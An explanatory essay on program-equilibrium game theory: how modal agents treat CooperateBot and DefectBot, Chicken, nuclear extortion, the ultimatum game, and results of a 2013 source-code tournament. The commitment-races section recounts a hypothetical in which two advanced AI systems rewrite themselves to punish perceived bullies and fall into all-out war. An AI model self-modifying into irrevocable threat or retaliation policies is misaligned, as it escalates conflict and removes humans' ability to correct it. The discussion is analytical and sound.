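If you knew which level was the highest, it would be rational to defect there too, since no higher level would punish you for it. But this reasoning doesn't extend to the lower levels, unlike in a repeated game between two reasoning players. These programs copy you without reasoning, so each lower level is worth defecting against only if the next level up is rare enough.

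### Why no program is best against every opponent

Someone can write an opponent to punish any particular program, but this might seem like cheating, because the opponent could recognise the program by its text. Modal agents can't do this, so we might hope that some modal agent would at least do best against other modal agents.

Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents treat some third modal agent differently, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, while PrudentBot defects against it. An agent that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot will therefore cooperate with FairBot, which gets 3 points, and defect against PrudentBot, which gets 1. FairBot then makes up for the points it lost by not exploiting CooperateBot.

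A modal agent can face incompatible demands even if nobody checks how it treats third programs. A reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues defined UnfairBot, which cooperates with you only if it can prove that you defect against it. Ideally, you would cooperate with FairBot for 3 points and defect against UnfairBot for 5. The reader proved that no modal agent can get both of them to cooperate:

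1. FairBot needs a proof in PA that you cooperate with FairBot. UnfairBot needs a proof in PA that you defect against UnfairBot.
2. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything. Every search that a modal agent runs would succeed, so the agent would act the same way against both opponents.
3. PA can verify step 2. If PA also proved that you act differently against the two opponents, it would follow that PA is consistent, and PA would have proved its own consistency.
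4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do that. So at least one of the two proofs doesn't exist.

DefectBot gets 5 points from UnfairBot and 1 from FairBot. PrudentBot gets 3 from FairBot and 1 from UnfairBot.

A more modest standard ignores punishment and requires only that a program make the right choice in each match, given how that opponent responds to it. PrudentBot fails this standard against JustBot, and modal agents in general fail it against opponents that are too complicated for them, such as the later WaitFairBots. Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem whether there is a useful definition of the best modal agent.

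Without such a definition, you can only compare programs against a particular population of opponents. One suggestion in the discussion of the paper was to assign higher probability to opponents with simpler code. This would probably favour exploiting CooperateBot, because CooperateBot is one of the shortest possible programs, while an observer that tests you against it has to contain both a description of CooperateBot and the testing code.

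### How common observers are

Some readers agreed with Barasz and colleagues that programs like TrollBot won't arise naturally. One argued that TrollBot is self-destructive because, if programs reproduced according to their scores, its share of the population would shrink to almost nothing from nearly any diverse starting point. Another replied that whether such programs arise is an empirical question, since many people consider certain strategies unfair for cultural or biological reasons and punish them, and a group of unfamiliar agents might punish strategies for reasons that seem arbitrary to us.

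The second reader is right that we can't settle the question by reasoning about programs alone, but observers should be rare among agents who only want points, because punishing other programs loses them points. An observer that defects against PrudentBot gets 1 point, where FairBot would have got 3. Submitting an observer therefore makes sense only if it persuades other people to cooperate with CooperateBot, or if you value punishment for its own sake. If everyone submits their programs at the same time, an observer can't persuade anyone unless its author announces it first.

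In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the organiser's sample entry cooperated only with opponents that would cooperate with CooperateBot. One entrant publicly said that they had submitted a program of this kind. They admitted that someone could write a program that passed the test and still defected against theirs, but said that this would be tricky because they weren't revealing the code.

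The declaration was false, and the announcer submitted a program that did the opposite, defecting only against programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. Anyone who believed the announcement and so cooperated with CooperateBot gave up points in every match against a CooperateBot, and the announcer's program defected against them as well.

At least two entrants spared CooperateBot because they were worried about observers, according to their comments below the organiser's report, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. One had entered a variation on PrudentBot, without the clause that exploited CooperateBot, because that clause would have made "justicebots" defect. They added that removing it looked like a bad idea in the end, since three of the 21 entries were CooperateBots. The other had cooperated with CooperateBot in the hope of tricking one kind of rival program, and was irritated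 to find three CooperateBots in the tournament. With the usual payoffs, and observers that also check how you treat them, sparing three CooperateBots would have been worthwhile only if there were at least four observers.

Some observers may also reward you for exploiting rocks. One reply to the false announcement joked that it is common sense to defect against CooperateBot, to punish it for cooperating with DefectBot. If both kinds of observer exist and both also check how you treat them, only the difference between their numbers matters. An agent that has no idea which kind is more common should ignore both and take the 2 points. To spare CooperateBot, you need evidence that observers who reward sparing it exist, and an anonymous claim on a forum is weak evidence.

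### When your policy affects which program you meet

How you would treat CooperateBot can also affect whether you meet it. Suppose another player predicts what you would do, then chooses whether to submit CooperateBot or DefectBot. They send CooperateBot with probability a if you would cooperate with it, and with probability b if you would defect against it. Otherwise they send DefectBot, which you defect against under either policy.

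- Sparing CooperateBot yields 3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a.
- Exploiting CooperateBot yields 5b + (1 − b) = 1 + 4b.

Sparing CooperateBot is better if a(R − P) > b(T − P). With the usual payoffs, a must be greater than 2b, so sparing CooperateBot has to make you more than twice as likely to meet it. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, you average 2.8 points by sparing it and 1.4 by exploiting it. If a and b are equal, your policy has no effect on what the other player sends, and exploiting CooperateBot is better.

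The player who chooses the program needs no sense of fairness to behave like this. Here are the payoffs, with yours first:

| The other player sends | You would spare CooperateBot | You would exploit CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If you would spare CooperateBot, the other player gets 3 points by sending it and 1 by sending DefectBot. If you would exploit it, they get 0 and 1. A self-interested player who can predict you perfectly will therefore send CooperateBot only if you would spare it, so a is 1 and b is 0. This makes selection a more robust reason than observers, who usually lose points by punishing you. Each program they could send is unresponsive, but the player and the program together behave like a conditional cooperator. (Selection can also work against you, if someone sends DefectBot because they expect you to give in to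 it.)

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A full box B corresponds to CooperateBot, and leaving the $1,000 behind corresponds to cooperating. In both problems the good outcome is already in front of you when you choose, and you have it only because someone predicted that you wouldn't take everything. If a and b are now your chances of finding box B full, then by the same formula you should leave the $1,000 if a > 1.001b. This condition is much weaker than a > 2b because $1,000 is tiny compared with $1,000,000, while the extra gain from defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is as large as the gain from mutual cooperation.

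The three decision theories agreed about a known CooperateBot when nothing else depended on the choice, but here they disagree, as they do about the transparent boxes. Causal and evidential agents defect if they have already received CooperateBot's code, while a functional agent cooperates if a > 2b.

A causal agent would object that the functional agent needlessly gives up 2 points, because the opponent's code is `return C` and no prediction can change it. A functional agent would reply that agents who take the 2 points rarely get the chance, and average 1.4 points instead of 2.8. Both are right about the payoffs, but they disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it earns once you know your situation, or by what agents who choose that way earn across all the situations they might be in.

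Causal and functional agents no longer disagree if the other player can read your submitted program before choosing theirs. Your submission then causally affects which program they send, so a causal agent would also submit a program that cooperates with CooperateBot if a > 2b. The two agents also agree if the other player goes only by your reputation from last year. Nothing you decide now affects a or b in that case, so a functional agent would exploit CooperateBot too.

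There was some real selection in the 2013 tournament. One person who submitted a CooperateBot explained in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that they had read the public discussion beforehand and found much more interest in enforcing mutual cooperation than in exploiting weak programs. They guessed that other programs would not exploit CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other. Another submitter had written copies of the strategies under discussion and run them against each other. CooperateBot ranked fairly high in these trials, partly because many of the strategies tested whether their opponents would cooperate with CooperateBot.

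These entrants sent CooperateBot because they expected others to spare it. But that expectation gave an individual opponent little reason to do so, because the entrants were responding to the discussion as a whole and couldn't see anyone's finished program. Suppose sparing CooperateBot raised your chance of meeting one from 14% to 15%. You would average 1.3 points by sparing it and 1.56 by exploiting it. Your policy would matter more if many other entrants reasoned as you did, because you would in effect be choosing for all of them.

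The entrant who relied on the discussion also admitted that their guess had been wrong. Another commenter pointed out that people who design programs to exploit others are unlikely to talk about it in public. The discussion therefore made a look higher than it was to anyone who took it as a fair sample of the entries.

### Doubt about the opponent

Suppose your opponent looks like CooperateBot, but there is a probability u that it is really a conditional cooperator. You get 3 points if you cooperate, whichever it is. If you defect, you get 1 point from a conditional cooperator and 5 from CooperateBot, for an average of 5 − 4u. In general, you should cooperate if

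u > (T − R) / (T − P).

With the usual values the threshold is 1/2, which gives the earlier rule that you should defect only if the opponent is more likely to be CooperateBot. The threshold is sensitive to T, the temptation to defect. If T were 4 instead of 5, you should cooperate whenever u is above 1/3.

Suppose the opponent is a conditional cooperator with probability u, CooperateBot with probability c, and DefectBot with probability d. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains you R − P = 2 points against a conditional cooperator, but loses you 2 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot. Cooperating is therefore better if 2u > 2c + d. For example, if u = 0.5, c = 0.3 and d = 0.2, cooperating yields 2.4 points on average and defecting yields 2.2.

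Your policy can affect how much doubt you face, because it can change how many opponents are hard to read. In the discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, someone suggested cooperating with very long programs by default if the search for a proof fails. Others objected that anyone could then write a program that looked complicated and always defected. The default might be reasonable against current opponents, but it would reward people for lowering u in the future.

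The opposite default also has a drawback, since it seems to mean defecting against anyone much smarter than you. One answer is that a smart program can still let a simpler opponent predict how it will treat that opponent. The discussion gives the example of a FairBot that alternates between looking for proofs that its opponent cooperates and proofs that it defects, using stronger and stronger proof systems. Its overall behaviour is very hard to predict, but it acts on a proof as soon as it finds one. If it finds one early, a simple opponent can work out what it will do in their match. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with it. You would then defect only against programs that don't let you find out how they will respond to you in particular.

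A programmer who writes a conditional cooperator can also find a proof of how it behaves and put it at the top of the source code. You then only have to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. If this took little effort and everyone knew about it, a program without a proof would be less likely to be a conditional cooperator, and u should be lower. If such proofs are impractical, as they may be for very complicated programs, their absence is much weaker evidence.

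### Caring about the other player, and other games

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the prison story, two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, each care much more about their own freedom than about the other's welfare. We can calculate how strong this preference must be for the game to remain a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose you value each point the other player gets w times as much as a point of your own.

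- Against CooperateBot, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so you should cooperate if w > 2/3.
- Against DefectBot, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so you should cooperate if w > 1/4.

In general, the thresholds are (T − R)/(R − S) against CooperateBot and (P − S)/(T − P) against DefectBot. The threshold is lower against DefectBot because you lose only 1 point by cooperating with it and it gains 4, whereas you lose 2 by cooperating with CooperateBot and it gains 3.

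| Weight on the other player's payoff | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | The game, in terms of what you care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect | Still a Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate | Chicken, where the best reply is the opposite of the other player's action |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | A game in which cooperating is always better |

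In the middle row, someone who values the other player's points at half their own would exploit CooperateBot and give in to DefectBot, so a little altruism does not protect generous players. A fixed weight on the other player's payoff makes you respond to how much your cooperation would help them, not to whether they deserve it. A dislike of exploiting someone who trusts you is a different motive. If you would give up more than 2 points to avoid doing so, cooperating with CooperateBot is rational, and you can still defect against DefectBot.

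Giving weight to an opponent's payoff can justify cooperation only if somebody receives that payoff. Nobody does when the opponent is a rock, but a CooperateBot in a tournament represents a player. Barasz and colleagues similarly warn against "concessions to rocks that happened not to fall" on you, but make an exception for things whose interests you care about.

Sometimes mutual cooperation is the best outcome for you even if you are completely selfish. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch smaller prey alone. Swapping two of the usual payoffs gives a game of this kind, in which mutual cooperation is worth 5 points and defecting on a cooperator is worth 3. Cooperating is then the best reply to CooperateBot, even without observers, selection, doubt or altruism. Defecting is still the best reply to DefectBot, because it earns 1 point instead of 0. If you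 know only that an unresponsive opponent cooperates with probability x, cooperating yields 5x on average and defecting yields 1 + 2x, so cooperating is better when x is above 1/3.

In this game, FairBot correctly cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 5 points. PrudentBot still requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It finds no such proof for CooperateBot, so it defects and gets 3 points.

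## Unresponsive programs that demand concessions

DefectBot's player would like you to give in, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma you do better by refusing, because mutual defection is better for you than conceding. In some other games, refusing leads to the worst outcome of all, which gives you a reason to meet an unresponsive program's demand.

### Yielding to a program that always dares

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses whether to yield or to dare. Here is one version, with your payoff first:

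| | Opponent yields | Opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| **You yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **You dare** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

In Chicken, yielding corresponds to cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and daring corresponds to defecting. The two worst outcomes are reversed, though, so it is worse for you if both players dare than if you yield to a player who dares. Against DareBot, a program that always dares, you get 1 point if you yield and −9 if you dare, so yielding is the best reply.

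The proof that you should defect against every unresponsive program in the Prisoner's Dilemma relied on P being higher than S. In Chicken, P is lower than S, so your best action depends on which unresponsive program you face. If the program dares with probability z whatever you do, you average 3 − 2z by yielding and 5 − 14z by daring. So you should dare if z is below 1/6 and yield if it is above 1/6.

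This would settle the matter if DareBots were a fixed part of the environment, but players choose to submit them. A player who submits DareBot gets 5 points if you yield and −9 if you don't, so anyone who can predict that you would yield has a good reason to submit it. Players might likewise submit CooperateBot to an agent they predict would cooperate with it, but with DareBot, being predictable hurts you.

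The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of bargaining before anyone wrote about program games. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says he will go no higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He is then telling the truth when he says he will go no higher, and the seller can take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

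Another of Schelling's examples is a driver who speeds up until he can't stop. Once the other driver realises this, she has to yield, because only she can still prevent the crash. The tactic works only if the commitment is irrevocable and the other side can see it. Both conditions are often hard for people to meet (the seller, for instance, might pay the third party to cancel the bet). A program game meets them automatically, because your program can read DareBot's one line of code and DareBot can't change it during the match.

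The person being threatened can use the same tactic. Schelling notes that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone who can't understand it, and that genuine obstinacy may be the best defence because it is the most convincing. But the other side has to see the obstinacy before committing to the threat. Otherwise the threat will already be in place, and both sides will suffer when the obstinate party ignores it.

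### Would it have dared anyway?

Some players would submit DareBot whatever you did, while others submit it only because you yield. Both kinds send the same code, so your program can't tell them apart by reading it, however good it is at finding proofs, and you have to choose one policy for both.

A firm agent dares against DareBot and yields to programs that yield to it. Let n be the share of opponents who would dare whatever you do. Suppose the rest submit DareBot if you would yield to it, but settle for mutual yielding if you are firm.

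- If you yield to DareBot, everyone sends it, and you get 1 point.
- If you are firm, you get −9 from a share n and 3 from everyone else, for an average of 3 − 12n.

Being firm beats yielding only if 3 − 12n > 1, so n must be below 1/6. You average 2.4 points by being firm if 5% of opponents would dare anyway, but only 0.6 if 20% would, in which case you should have yielded.

The decision theories disagree here, as they did over selection. A causal agent that chooses its action during the match concedes in both cases, while a functional agent refuses to concede when n is below 1/6.

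This result relies on several assumptions:

- Everyone outside the share n predicts your policy correctly before choosing a program.
- All of them would exploit you if you yielded, and none of them would if you were firm.
- Your policy doesn't change n itself.
- Every match has the same stakes, and you care only about your average score.

We can relax the first two by writing y for the chance that an opponent dares if you are the yielding type, and f for the chance if you are firm. You average 3 − 2y by yielding and 3 − 12f by being firm, so being firm is better only if y > 6f, which means opponents must be less than a sixth as likely to dare when you are firm as when you yield.

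| Opponents | y | f | You yield | You are firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dare anyway, and the rest adapt | 100% | 5% | 1 | 2.4 |
| 5% dare anyway, and 15% of the rest fail to adapt | 100% | 19.25% | 1 | 0.69 |
| All are hostile, and nobody adapts | 100% | 100% | 1 | −9 |
| 4% dare anyway, 10% dare only if you yield, and 86% never dare | 14% | 4% | 2.72 | 2.52 |

If hostile players don't adapt, y equals f, and yielding is better as long as anyone dares. This is true even if they wrote their programs hoping you would yield. They may have submitted the programs before they heard of you, or expected most other people to yield and never considered you in particular. Your firmness can't deter them, so they belong with the players who would have dared anyway.

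The last row shows that the 1/6 rule can also fail in a mostly peaceful population. Only 4% of opponents would dare regardless of what you do, but so few others (10%) would exploit you if you conceded that deterring them isn't worth the extra crashes.

### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

Refusing to concede can lead to a much lower payoff than in Chicken. The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third action, Nuke. If either player chooses it, both get −100.

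An extorter is a program that nukes you unless you cooperate, and defects if you do. You get 0 points if you cooperate with it and −100 if you do anything else, so giving in is the best reply. FairBot never gives in, so it gets −100.

Yudkowsky argues that agents shouldn't give in to such threats, in a passage quoted in a LessWrong question, *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (May 2025). His benchmark is that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock. Acting like a rock is simple and takes few resources, so an agent doing worse than a rock should copy it. He makes an exception for opponents that want to punish particular decision procedures and will accept a loss to do so.

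He then asks why anyone would write an extorter. Nuking a rock that always defects gets you −100 when you could have had 1, so you would never write a program for that purpose. The only reason to threaten is that you expect your opponent to notice the threat and cooperate. An agent that can't respond to threats gives nobody a reason to threaten it, so it's better off than one that can. But it should still respond to offers that benefit both sides, so that it can move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation with a willing opponent.

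The distinction between threats and offers matters because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, successful bargaining makes other people more likely to trade with you, but giving in to extortion makes them more likely to extort you. Giving in to a demand for $10,000 may therefore cost you much more than $10,000.

The questioner replied that there was a good reason to nuke rocks. If a threatener spares rocks, its victims can escape by turning themselves into rocks. It might therefore nuke every opponent that refuses, including actual rocks, to keep the others convinced that surrender is their best option. The threatener has in effect become a rock too, one that always demands a concession. The questioner asked whether a logical decision theorist would refuse and get both sides nuked, or do "the sensible thing" and cooperate.

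Schelling had already described this motive. A threatener may have nothing to gain from carrying out a particular threat, but may do it anyway to make future threats more credible. If the victims would otherwise have been conditional cooperators, the threatener gains 2 points from each victim (5 instead of 3) and loses 101 from each rock (−100 instead of 1). It therefore comes out ahead only if there are more than 50 victims for every rock, which requires nearly everyone to give in.

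The questioner's example also shows that the benchmark alone isn't a reason to refuse. Against someone who nukes rocks, a rock gets −100 and an agent that gives in gets 0, so giving in easily meets the benchmark of doing at least as well as a rock. The case for refusing depends on Yudkowsky's further claim that nobody would have made the threat if you were known to refuse. If this threatener formed its policy because of what everyone else does, your refusal alone won't change it, though it could change if most of its potential victims reasoned as you do.

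In the thread under *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, one of the people who answered the question distinguished extorters that predicted your response from extorters that would have been there anyway, much as we did for Chicken. With the payoffs they chose, refusing is better if less than 7.27% of extorters are of the second kind, and they doubted that the real figure would be so high. With the usual payoffs, the threshold is only 2.9%. If a fraction n of extorters are of the second kind and the rest would settle for mutual cooperation, refusing averages 3 − 103n, while giving in gets 0.

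Another answer recommended a "Prudent Extorter", which doesn't nuke rocks and cooperates with its own kind. It does better than the simple extorter in both kinds of match, but a prudent and a simple extorter nuke each other if they meet. Sparing rocks also brings back the weakness that worried the questioner, since a victim can escape by becoming a rock.

A third suggestion was to cooperate with a probable extorter some of the time, but refuse often enough that extorting you yields less than cooperating with you. This lets you discourage threats without suffering the threatened harm every time you meet someone who can't be discouraged.

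### A fixed demand in the ultimatum game

Conceding only some of the time is easiest to understand in the ultimatum game. One player, the Proposer, suggests how to split $10. The other, the Responder, accepts or refuses the split, and if the Responder refuses, both get nothing. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares how different decision theorists would play.

Causal and evidential decision theorists both accept an offer of $1, because the offer has already been made and a dollar is better than nothing. A Proposer that knows this will offer them $1. A logical decision theorist can instead adopt a policy of rejecting any offer below $9. A causal Proposer that can predict this policy will offer $9, because keeping $1 is the best it can do.

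It is much less clear what two logical decision theorists should do, since each could try to commit to taking $9 before the other does. Yudkowsky says nobody has derived a formal solution, but he offers an informal one. Suppose the Responder thinks $5 each is fair. It always accepts $5 or more, and it accepts a smaller offer of q dollars with a probability just below 5/(10 − q). For an offer of $4, this is about 83%, so the Proposer, who keeps $6 if the Responder accepts, gets slightly less than $5 on average. The Proposer can't gain by making unfair offers, but the Responder still gets about $3.30 on average, instead of the nothing it would get by always rejecting them.

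The probabilistic rule also makes small disagreements about fairness less costly. If the Responder always refused anything below $5 and the Proposer thought $4.99 was fair, they would both get nothing. Under this rule, the Responder accepts $4.99 more than 99% of the time.

Suppose you are the Proposer, and the Responder is a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9. Like DareBot, it ignores your reasoning and leaves you with $1 or nothing. Yudkowsky says you should offer it $9 with at most 55% probability, so that it averages less than the fair $5. Otherwise people could get $9 from you by turning themselves into simple robots.

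He limits this advice to robots that somebody designed. If a field yields an "unfair" amount of grain, you shouldn't refuse to harvest it, because the yield doesn't depend on what you would accept. If you refused, you would go hungry and future fields would yield no more.

People seem to make a similar distinction. According to Yudkowsky, a 2003 study by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that Responders were far more likely to accept $2 if they knew the rules stopped the Proposer from offering more. Someone who wanted to discourage low offers would reject $2 only if the Proposer could have offered more, whereas someone who simply disliked unequal splits would reject it in either case.

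Another set of results that he reports gives the following acceptance rates. The last column multiplies each rate by what the Proposer keeps:

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

Lower offers earn the Proposer less on average, as the rule requires, but people reject very low offers far more often than they need to. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense if some other Responders are too forgiving. Suppose you accept $3 with a probability of 70%, which gives the Proposer $4.90 on average. That is less than the $5 from an even split, so it deters a Proposer who knows they are facing you. But if more than 1 in 14 people accept $3 with a probability of 90%, a Proposer who can't tell you apart from them does better by offering everyone $3. To deter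 that Proposer, you would have to accept $3 less often.

The same rule works in the other two games. In Chicken, if you yield with probability c, DareBot's player averages 14c − 9, which is less than the 3 points from mutual yielding as long as c is below 6/7. You can therefore yield to DareBot almost 86% of the time and still give nobody a reason to send it. The following table compares conceding with just under the highest safe probability to always refusing. The last two columns show how many of your opponents can be ones who would make the demand whatever your policy before always conceding becomes better for you. All other opponents adapt to your policy and settle for the fair outcome.

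| Game | Highest safe chance of conceding | Limit if you always refuse | Limit if you concede partially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 86% | 17% | 58% |
| Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma | 98% | 2.9% | 61% |
| Ultimatum game, $9 demanded | 56% | 80% | 90% |

Partial concession helps most in the nuclear game, where refusal does so much damage that a 2% chance of it is enough to deter an extorter. But these figures are optimistic. If you concede with the highest safe probability, a threatener expects to lose almost nothing by threatening you, so it may go ahead if it slightly misjudges the payoffs or thinks you might be bluffing. Conceding somewhat less often would leave a margin for error. You also need to know the threatener's payoffs, and it has to believe that you will refuse when the random draw comes out that way.

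### The rock that gets $9

The ultimatum game also raises a problem for the benchmark of doing at least as well as a rock. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a symmetrical version, in which both players name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they named; otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose a logical decision theorist plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it. If the rock is natural, the best reply is to name $1, so the rock gets $9. But two logical decision theorists who play each other can average at most $5 each, because the game is symmetrical. The rock therefore does better against a logical decision theorist than another logical decision theorist would. An agent can't do as well by copying the rock, because the opponent concedes only to natural rocks and would refuse one that somebody had made to extract the concession.

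The post extends this to every possible agent, X:

1. Suppose X always names $1 against the $9 rock. Then the rock gets $9 when it plays X, while X averages at most $5 when it plays a copy of itself.
2. Suppose X sometimes names more than $1 against the $9 rock. It gets nothing when it does, so it averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it would always have got $1.

So for any agent, there is an opponent against which some rock does better. This includes an agent that concedes 55% of the time, because it falls under the second case and averages only $0.55 against the rock.

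One commenter objected that the game is unfair because the payoffs depend on what kind of agent you are and not just on what you choose. The author replied that the opponent is a logical decision theorist, and if playing one is unfair, it is strange to call logical decision theory the best theory for fair games. Another commenter objected to the comparison, arguing that a rational agent should do as well as anyone else would *in its place*, not as well as its opponent, and that the $9 rock gets nothing if it plays another $9 rock. This objection doesn't work against the second case, because the comparison there is with the $1 rock, which would do better in the agent's place.

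Yudkowsky's exception arguably covers the first case, because an opponent that refuses designed rocks gives up $1 to punish a particular kind of agent. But then the exception applies to everyone who follows Yudkowsky's advice about robots, so the benchmark guarantees less than it first seems to.

### Commitment races

If being unresponsive is an advantage because others have to work around it, agents have an incentive to become unresponsive before anybody else does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what could happen among "consequentialists", agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care whether malicious behaviour in the past created their current options. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves unless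 they have a strong enough reputation to protect.

When two of these agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins. "First" need not mean first in clock time. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the other at its own pace and gives in to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. So an agent can gain an advantage by committing before it has thought about what its opponent will do, and thinking for too long can put it at a disadvantage.

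Each agent may then commit without knowing that the other has done the same. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter and can make irrevocable offers. If each signs a final offer before the other's letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible positions and no sale takes place.

The Chicken payoffs show why an agent would take this risk. Suppose your opponent commits to daring with probability z before learning what you have done, and otherwise yields. The earlier calculation shows that committing first is worthwhile if z is below 1/6. If you both commit with probability 1/6, neither of you can gain by changing, and you crash in one match out of 36. You each average about 2.67 points, compared with 3 if neither of you ever committed.

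Kokotajlo is more worried about agents that commit before they understand what they are committing to. In his example, two advanced AI systems think about game theory, then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But they use different standard formulas for a fair bargain, so when they meet many years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they are locked into all-out war. Both would have benefited from learning more before they committed, but each had an incentive to commit early.

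Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Part of his reply is that software can make commitments that people can't, since it only has to alter its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. This would have gone badly if she had been physically able to commit to it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks they might be.

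Yudkowsky's advice to ignore threats doesn't clearly prevent a race, because a threatener can follow it too. The target wants a policy of never giving in so that nobody will threaten it, and the threatener wants a policy of never backing down so that its targets will give in. Each policy works if the other side is responsive, but if neither side is, both get −9 in Chicken or −100 in the nuclear game. Partial concession reduces the damage only if at least one side uses it, and a threatener that has already committed may not have allowed for it.

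In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a way for superintelligent AI systems (ASI) to avoid commitment races. An agent would make its own commitment before simulating its opponent, so the opponent's commitments couldn't influence it. Within days, the author added a note that they had found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. They now claimed only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

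## How naive programs fare in tournaments and populations

An unresponsive program's score depends on which programs it meets. CooperateBot does well only against opponents that don't exploit it, and DefectBot does well only against opponents that cooperate even though it defects. Tournaments and population models show how often each program meets such opponents.

### The 2013 source-code tournament

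The 2013 tournament that prompted the false announcement about an observer program took place on the online forum LessWrong. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once. The payoffs were T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0. If a program crashed or ran for more than ten seconds, the organiser paid it as if it had cooperated and paid its opponent as if it had defected. Three people submitted CooperateBot, and nobody submitted DefectBot.

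According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs all ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner, submitted by Margaret Sy, was written to defect 80% of the time, and the other two were equally likely to cooperate or defect.

Part of the explanation is that many of the more elaborate entries simulate their opponents. This works badly against a random program, which may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the match. Luck also mattered, since each pair met only once. Sy's program would be expected to cooperate in about 4 of its 20 matches, but it cooperated in only one. The chance of it cooperating at most once was about 7%.

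One reader reran the whole tournament 100 times to average out the luck:

| Entry | What it did | Official score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the three CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone in the official run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
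| rpglover64 | Defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| The three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 28 and 26 | About 26.1 each |

The CooperateBots came 16th, 17th and 18th in the reruns. A CooperateBot gets 2 points from each opponent that cooperates and nothing from the rest, so a mean score of 26.1 implies that about 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated. Two of those were the other CooperateBots, so about 11 of the remaining 18 opponents cooperated.

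The entrant who submitted CooperateBot expected other programs to cooperate with it but fail to cooperate with each other. Most programs did cooperate with it. But a program that always defects gets at least 1 point from every match and 3 from each opponent that cooperates, so over 20 matches CooperateBot outscores it only if CooperateBot has more than ten extra cooperating opponents. About 8 opponents per run cooperated with Selbram's program, which was a DefectBot in practice. CooperateBot had 5 more than that, too few to outscore it.

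Selbram designed a program to cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly and to defect against all others, including CooperateBots and random programs. Selbram expected many more entries to pass this test. In the official run the program defected against all 20 of its opponents, so it behaved like a DefectBot, which Selbram hadn't intended. It still came second in the reruns, because the field contained so many programs that were worth defecting against.

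It is also a fair guide to how a real DefectBot would have done. Its official 34 points mean seven opponents cooperated with it, and another reader found that five of them would always have cooperated with DefectBot. The entry that finished last, for example, would have cooperated because DefectBot's code didn't contain certain words, such as "eval" and "thread".

### What sparing CooperateBot was worth

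Quinn's program did slightly better than selbram's, and the main difference between them is that Quinn's cooperated with the CooperateBots. This lost it 1 point against each of the three, or 3 in total. But about 7 of the other 17 entries cooperated with Quinn's program, compared with 5 for selbram's. Each extra cooperating opponent is worth 2 points to a program that defects, so Quinn's program gained about 4 points from the rest of the field.

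Several entries tested how their opponents treated CooperateBot, which probably explains some of the difference. This is the tournament's closest thing to evidence that observers can make cooperating with CooperateBot worthwhile. The evidence is weak, though, because the two programs differed in other ways and the net gain was only about 1 point out of 37. Quinn passed the observers' test and then defected against them.

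Some entrants passed up the 3 points for a similar reason. BloodyShrimp, whose program came fourth in the reruns, explained that failing to exploit simple programs was sometimes a necessary side effect of trying to trick complex ones. On this account, the entrants knew some programs would be simple but overestimated how many would be complex.

People also submit naive programs for reasons other than winning. A second CooperateBot submitter wanted a baseline for measuring the other entries, and didn't know Scheme, the tournament's programming language, well enough to write something more complicated in the time available.

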